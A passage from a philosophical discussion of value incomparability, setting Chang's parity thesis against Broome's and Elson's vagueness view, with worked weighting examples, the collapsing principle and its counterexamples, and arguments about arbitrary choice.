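| Sculptor | Total if the first respect weighs 0.4 (Mozart: 5.60) | Total if it weighs 0.6 (Mozart: 6.40) | Is Mozart ahead on every weighting? |
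|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 1.60 | 2.40 | yes |
| (4, 4) | 4.00 | 4.00 | yes |
| (4, 6.6) | 5.56 | 5.04 | yes |
| (4, 6.7) | 5.62 | 5.08 | no |
| (4, 8) | 6.40 | 5.60 | no |

Mozart is more creative than every sculptor up to (4, 6.6), but not the one at (4, 6.7). He isn't less or equally creative either, because the result depends on the weighting. An incomparabilist can say that comparability ends here, after a change of 0.1 in one respect.

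The change is less mysterious than Chang's defence of the principle suggests. At (4, 6.6) Mozart is ahead on every weighting in the range. At (4, 6.7) he is still ahead across about 98.5 per cent of the range, and the sculptor leads only near one end, by at most 0.02. This small change in the facts about the two artists is enough to make "ahead on every weighting" false.

The example also bears on Chang's restriction of the principle to cases where we balance one respect against another. From (4, 4.1) to (4, 6.6), each sculptor is better than Mozart in the second respect, but Mozart is still better overall because of his lead in the first. So balancing gives a clear answer for these 26 sculptors, and then stops giving one. Raz and Boot both thought something like this could happen, and the model shows that the idea is at least coherent, though not that creativity works this way.

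So far the edge is sharp, but only because we fixed the lowest reasonable weight at exactly 0.4. At 0.41, the switch comes between 6.7 and 6.8, and at 0.39, it comes between 6.5 and 6.6. If it is unclear what the lowest reasonable weight is, it is also unclear where the switch comes. This is another reason to doubt Chang's suggestion that an all-or-nothing word can't be vague. Mozart is either ahead on every reasonable weighting or he isn't, but it can be unclear which, because "reasonable" is vague.

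Thomas, writing about similar arguments, explains why each step can seem true even though the chain fails. On one popular theory of vagueness, a claim is nearly true if it holds on nearly all the acceptable ways of making its vague words precise. Suppose we could acceptably set the lower limit anywhere from 0.38 to 0.42. The switch could then come at any of five steps between 6.4 and 6.9, but each of these steps makes no difference on more than three quarters of the range of acceptable limits. With steps of 0.01, the figure rises to over 97 per cent. The claim that a step makes no difference is then nearly true for every step. An argument that uses only two or three such claims is fairly reliable, but one that uses 800 is not.

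### Is the step to parity easier to accept?

Chang's own view also requires a small step that changes how the sculptor compares with Mozart. Someone who believes in parity can use the same numbers and say that the sculptor at (4, 6.6) is worse than Mozart, while the one at (4, 6.7) is on a par with him. Rabinowicz's account of parity has a similar structure, but uses permissible preference orderings instead of reasonable weightings.

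But it also seems plausible that if Mozart is more creative than one sculptor, he is more creative than the next, who is only very slightly better. Repeating this step often enough would show that Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, which Chang denies. So she must reject this principle while keeping the one about comparability, even though both seem plausible for much the same reason. Calling the boundary between "worse" and "on a par" blurred would not remove the difficulty, because an incomparabilist can say the same about the boundary between comparability and incomparability.

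Chang's best answer is that a step into parity changes the kind of difference in value between two items, while a step into incomparability would leave no difference in value at all. Depending on the weighting, Mozart leads the sculptor at (4, 6.6) by between 0.04 and 1.36. Against the sculptor at (4, 6.7), the lead runs from −0.02 to 1.32. The range now extends to both sides of zero, so in the range model of Chang's thesis, the pair has gone from one kind of difference to another. We already accept that small changes can do this. If one parcel is a gram lighter than another, adding a gram makes them equal in weight. A step into incomparability would be stranger, because it is hard to see how moving the ends of the range by a few hundredths could remove the difference in value altogether.

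This is a reason to find the step to parity easier to accept, but it depends on Chang's understanding of incomparability. An incomparabilist can accept all the numbers in the example and say that Mozart and the sculptor are incomparable *because* the range extends to both sides of zero. On this view, the only thing lost at (4, 6.7) is Mozart's lead on every weighting. Chang could reply that this view describes parity and calls it incomparability. To settle that, we would have to decide whether such a range amounts to a positive relation between the two artists, and adding more small steps to the chain would not help.

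## Are the options on a par, or is it vague which is better?

John Broome also compares one fixed option with a long series of others, but he reaches a different conclusion from Chang. In his 1997 essay *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?*, he argued that when an option from the middle of the series is compared with the fixed one, it is indeterminate which is better, but the two are not incomparable.

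Broome calls this arrangement a standard configuration. In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson (2014) describes a version where the fixed option is a job in philosophy and the series consists of banking jobs with different salaries. The philosophy job is clearly better than a banking job that pays $10,000 a year and clearly worse than one that pays $1 million. At some salaries in between, neither job seems better, but they don't seem equally good either.

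On the vagueness view, it is indeterminate whether "better" applies in this zone. Broome explains vagueness by supervaluation, the theory that a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, called sharpenings. A claim is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. On each sharpening of "better", one of the two jobs is better or they are equally good. So it is definitely true that one of the three familiar relations holds, even though it is indeterminate which.

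Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, gives a simple model. Katie, who lives in Sweden, is choosing between an expensive trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba, and a cheaper beach holiday in Florida. Each holiday gets a score for price and a score for adventure, and it is vague whether a point for price is worth 0.5 or 0.6 of a point for adventure. With some invented scores, the totals look like this:

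| Holiday | Price | Adventure | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churchill | 2 | 9 | 10.00 | 10.20 |
| Florida | 9 | 5 | 9.50 | 10.40 |
| Florida, slightly cheaper | 9.1 | 5 | 9.55 | 10.46 |

The cheaper Florida trip is definitely better than the original one, but it is still indeterminate whether it is better than Churchill. This is the pattern behind the small-improvement argument, and here it arises without any exception to the Trichotomy Thesis. The argument's mistake is to assume that neither holiday is better, when one of them is better at each rate. (If rates between 0.5 and 0.6 are acceptable too, the original holidays tie at one of them. But at that rate the cheaper Florida trip is better than Churchill, so a different premise is false.)

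On every sharpening, some positive relation holds between the two holidays, so they are definitely comparable. Someone who holds the vagueness view can therefore accept the chaining argument's conclusion, and even the small-difference principle, and still reject parity.

### The collapsing principle

Broome's argument against a zone of incomparability rests on what he calls the collapsing principle. Under this principle, X is better than Y if it is false that Y is better than X and not false that X is better than Y. The idea is that X already has the advantage, so it is hard to see what more it would need to be better. Broome meant the principle to apply to every comparative, including "redder" and "taller".

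Suppose that the philosophy job is definitely neither better than, worse than nor as good as any banking job that pays between $100,000 and $150,000. Suppose also that this zone has a blurred upper edge, so that it is indeterminate whether the banking job at $151,000 is still in the zone or is better than the philosophy job. Then:

1. It is false that the philosophy job is better than the banking job at $151,000. It isn't better than the one at $150,000, and the extra money only improves the banking job.
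2. It is not false that the banking job at $151,000 is better than the philosophy job, because this is indeterminate.
3. By the collapsing principle, the banking job at $151,000 is better than the philosophy job.
4. So it was not indeterminate after all.

The same reasoning applies to any job at the edge, so the zone cannot have a blurred edge. Broome finds it implausible that the edge is perfectly sharp, and concludes that there is no such zone. The reasoning uses only the claim that neither job is better, so it applies equally if the jobs in the zone are on a par with the philosophy job. If the argument works, it refutes Chang as well as Raz.

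Chang (2022), in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, objects that we can't always arrange options in a series of increasing goodness, because a small change may bring in a new value or upset the balance of the whole. Her own argument needs only one suitable series, while Broome's has to cover every hard case. This is a fair objection to how widely Broome's argument applies, but it doesn't defend parity against his argument in cases where such a series exists, as it seems to for salaries.

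### Counterexamples

The more serious objection is to the collapsing principle itself, which Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, calls dubious. In one of his examples, Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf is better at rhetoric. It may be indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. If so, Beth is definitely not better than Alf, and it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth. The principle then implies that Alf is definitely better, which seems wrong. Broome replied that the example assumes the kind of indeterminacy that the principle rules out.

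This reply doesn't apply to a counterexample from Elson. One set of men is "settaller" than another if it contains more tall men. Set A contains ten tall men, set B contains ten tall men and one borderline case, and set C contains eleven tall men. A is definitely not settaller than B, and it is indeterminate whether B is settaller than A. By the collapsing principle, B is settaller than A, which can be true only if the borderline man is tall. But the same reasoning about B and C shows that C is settaller than B, so he is not tall. The principle therefore leads to a contradiction given only the harmless assumption that one man is borderline tall.

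In 2022 Broome accepted a similar counterexample about the sizes of countries. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he now treats the principle only as some evidence, since it may still hold in ordinary cases. He also points out that Elson's example contains no zone where all three familiar relations definitely fail. Carlson proposed a weaker principle, later defended by Andersson and Herlitz, on which X need only be better than Y *or equally good*. This avoids Elson's contradiction and still rules out a zone with blurred edges, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it. Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009) also describes a formal model in which vagueness and incommensurability coexist. So the 1997 argument no longer gives a good reason to reject parity.

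Elson nevertheless accepts the vagueness view, for a simpler reason. Words like "stingy" must be vague if "rich" is, because whether a donation of £5 a month is stingy depends on whether the donor is rich. And when a comparison involves several respects, it is usually vague how much of one makes up for a given loss in another. Vagueness would therefore produce something very like hard cases even if parity did not exist, and Elson thinks that anyone who adds a fourth relation must show that it explains something vagueness doesn't. His argument doesn't prove that there is no parity, but the demand is reasonable, and Chang has tried to meet it.

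### Sartre's student

Broome's newer argument concerns choices. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French Forces in Britain. Suppose the student can leave by a fairly safe route on Monday, but decides to stay. On Tuesday only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it. If staying is hard to compare with leaving by either route, neither decision seems wrong. But he has taken the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one.

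If all three familiar relations definitely fail in both choices, each decision was definitely permissible, and it is hard to say what went wrong. On the vagueness view, the student made a mistake. On every sharpening, either leaving by the safe route is better than staying, or staying is better than leaving by the dangerous one. If the safe route isn't better than staying, staying is at least as good as the safe route and therefore better than the dangerous one. So one of the two decisions was definitely wrong, although there may be no fact about which. Broome adds that vagueness comes in degrees. The safer the route, the more sharpenings there are on which leaving is better, and the less permissible it is to stay.

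Broome used to think that the student might have done nothing wrong, and Chang now thinks so too. She calls this kind of loss "normative leakage" and argues that hard cases are valuable partly because they allow it. If there were always a best option or a tie, reasons would determine every detail of our lives. When options are on a par, we can commit ourselves to one of them, which gives us a new reason to choose it. We can also change direction later and lose something by it without having made a mistake.

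The idea that people can change their minds in this way is attractive, and Broome can accept much of it. If the safe route was close to being definitely better than staying, the mistake was mostly in staying on Monday, and the student may reasonably correct it on Tuesday. Chang's position also weakens her objection that Raz's view permits trades that end in a worse cup of tea, since this is not much of a criticism if such losses can be perfectly rational.

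### Do hard cases feel like borderline cases?

Chang's older argument against vagueness appeals to how the cases strike us. Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, and Chang says that to the extent that we are willing to call him bald, we are also willing to call him not bald. But after studying the work of Aye and Bea, the two philosophers the appointments committee compared, we are inclined to say that Aye is not more talented than Bea, and are not also inclined to say that she is.

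According to Chang, Ryan Wasserman replied that the difference may arise because "bald" describes one person while "more talented than" relates two. We can test this by comparing two people for baldness. In one of Elson's examples, Hank has fewer hairs, spread thinly over his head, and Henry has more and thicker hairs in a ring around his scalp. Many people would probably say that neither is balder, just as the committee says that neither philosopher is more talented. If this is a case of vagueness, the feeling that neither is ahead doesn't show that a hard case is something other than vagueness.

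Chang could say that Hank and Henry are on a par in baldness. She tentatively suggests that a bicycle and a piece of lumber may be on a par in bulkiness, so she doesn't rule out parity outside questions of value. But if she says this about Hank and Henry, the feeling doesn't help us decide between parity and vagueness, because each side can explain it.

### Can a coin settle the question?

Chang puts more weight on a second argument. In Chang's example, Jack has to sort items by whether a word applies to them. He knows all the relevant facts, and there is no prize or deadline. When he gets to Herbert, a borderline case, he may as well flip a coin. If Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they have no real disagreement. But a coin flip seems out of place when Jack has to decide a hard case, such as whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo. If Jill disagrees with him about that, they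 have something to argue about. Chang calls the question that remains after an arbitrary decision a "resolutional remainder", and thinks that hard cases have one, unlike borderline cases.

Some critics took this to be a point about unease, which we might feel simply because careers and moral choices matter so much. In 2022 Chang replied that the point is whether the question is still open, regardless of how anyone feels about it. A teacher who arbitrarily declares Timmy's finger painting more beautiful than Tommy's has not settled which is more beautiful, even though almost nothing depends on the answer. Chang also extended the argument to vagueness in the world itself, such as whether a water droplet is part of a cloud. She explains the remainder by parity. If the two paintings are on a par, declaring one better can't settle how they compare.

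Elson replies that if Jack and Jill both know that neither artist is definitely more creative, they have nothing left to argue about. He also describes two admissions officers with one place left to fill. One applicant has slightly better test scores and the other has done somewhat more volunteering. Choosing arbitrarily seems equally acceptable whether the officers must admit the better candidate or follow a vague rule about "substantially fewer" hours of volunteering.

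This example shows that we may *choose* arbitrarily in a hard case, which Chang can accept. It doesn't show that the choice settles who is the better candidate. But a coin flip may not settle whether Herbert is bald, either. Magnell (2024), in *Vague Disagreements*, argues that the vagueness view doesn't commit its defenders to saying that it does, and Zeller (2025), in *Against metaphysics by fiat*, argues that it doesn't.

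Zeller contrasts Herbert with a ball that lands exactly on a goal line when the rules don't say whether this counts as a goal. We could perhaps settle that case by a free decision, because there is no reason to decide either way. But Herbert resembles bald men in some ways and men with hair in others, so there are reasons on both sides, and they remain even after a coin flip settles the case. Zeller supports this with experiments in which people classified a series of colours running from orange to yellow. People who started at the orange end called some middle patches yellow, while those who started at the yellow end called the same patches not yellow. This suggests that we classify borderline cases by their resemblance to clear ones.

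These experiments test how people use words, so they can't show by themselves what would settle a question. Still, Zeller's main point seems right. The coin doesn't change Herbert's hair, and if Jack uses it to pick a new, more precise meaning for "bald", he has answered a different question. Chang had warned that denying that we can settle borderline cases arbitrarily would require a new account of vagueness. Zeller thinks the denial is compatible with several existing theories, including supervaluation. If so, Herbert's case leaves a remainder too, and the supposed difference between the cases disappears.

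Chang also distinguishes parity from vagueness by noting that people argue about whether originality matters more than clarity in a philosopher, but not in the same way about which precise meaning to give "bald". She likewise objects to Elson that rival conceptions of justice are substantive views and not just sharpenings of a vague word. This is true, but it isn't clear that it supports parity. If the argument about originality and clarity has a right answer precise enough to settle the comparison, then one philosopher is more talented or they are equally talented. If the argument can only rule out unreasonable weightings and leaves several, a defender of vagueness can say that those weightings are the sharpenings.

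### Comparability without a chain

In *The Case for Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) argue for comparability from the logic of comparative words. They borrow an example from an earlier author to show that some rules hold for every comparative. If someone invents the word "glof" and tells us that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we know that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. They think another such rule is that, of any two things that are F to some degree, one is at least as F as the other. Applied to goodness, this rule amounts to the Trichotomy Thesis without its "if comparable". If it holds, the options in every hard case are comparable and never on a par, though we may not know which relation holds between them, or it may be vague which one does.

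Some of the arguments use a principle called Strong Monotonicity, which holds that anything good is better than anything that isn't. To see how this can rule out parity, suppose that a law career is on a par with a philosophy career both before and after a small raise, and that the raise is just enough to make the law career good. If the philosophy career is good, it is better than the law career before the raise. If it isn't good, it is worse than the law career after the raise. Either way, the two careers can't be on a par both before and after the raise. The same reasoning applies to incomparability.

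*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2024) replies to the arguments that start from this principle. One way to resist the principle is to say that a career is good only if it scores at least 5 on every reasonable weighting of two respects. If the weight of the first respect ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, as in the Mozart example, a career with scores of (5, 5) always totals 5, so it is good. A career with scores of (10, 1) totals between 4.6 and 6.4, so it is not good, but it is ahead of the first on some weightings. The first career is therefore not better on every weighting. Someone who resists the principle this way has to say "this career is good and that one isn't, but this one isn't better", which sounds close to a contradiction.
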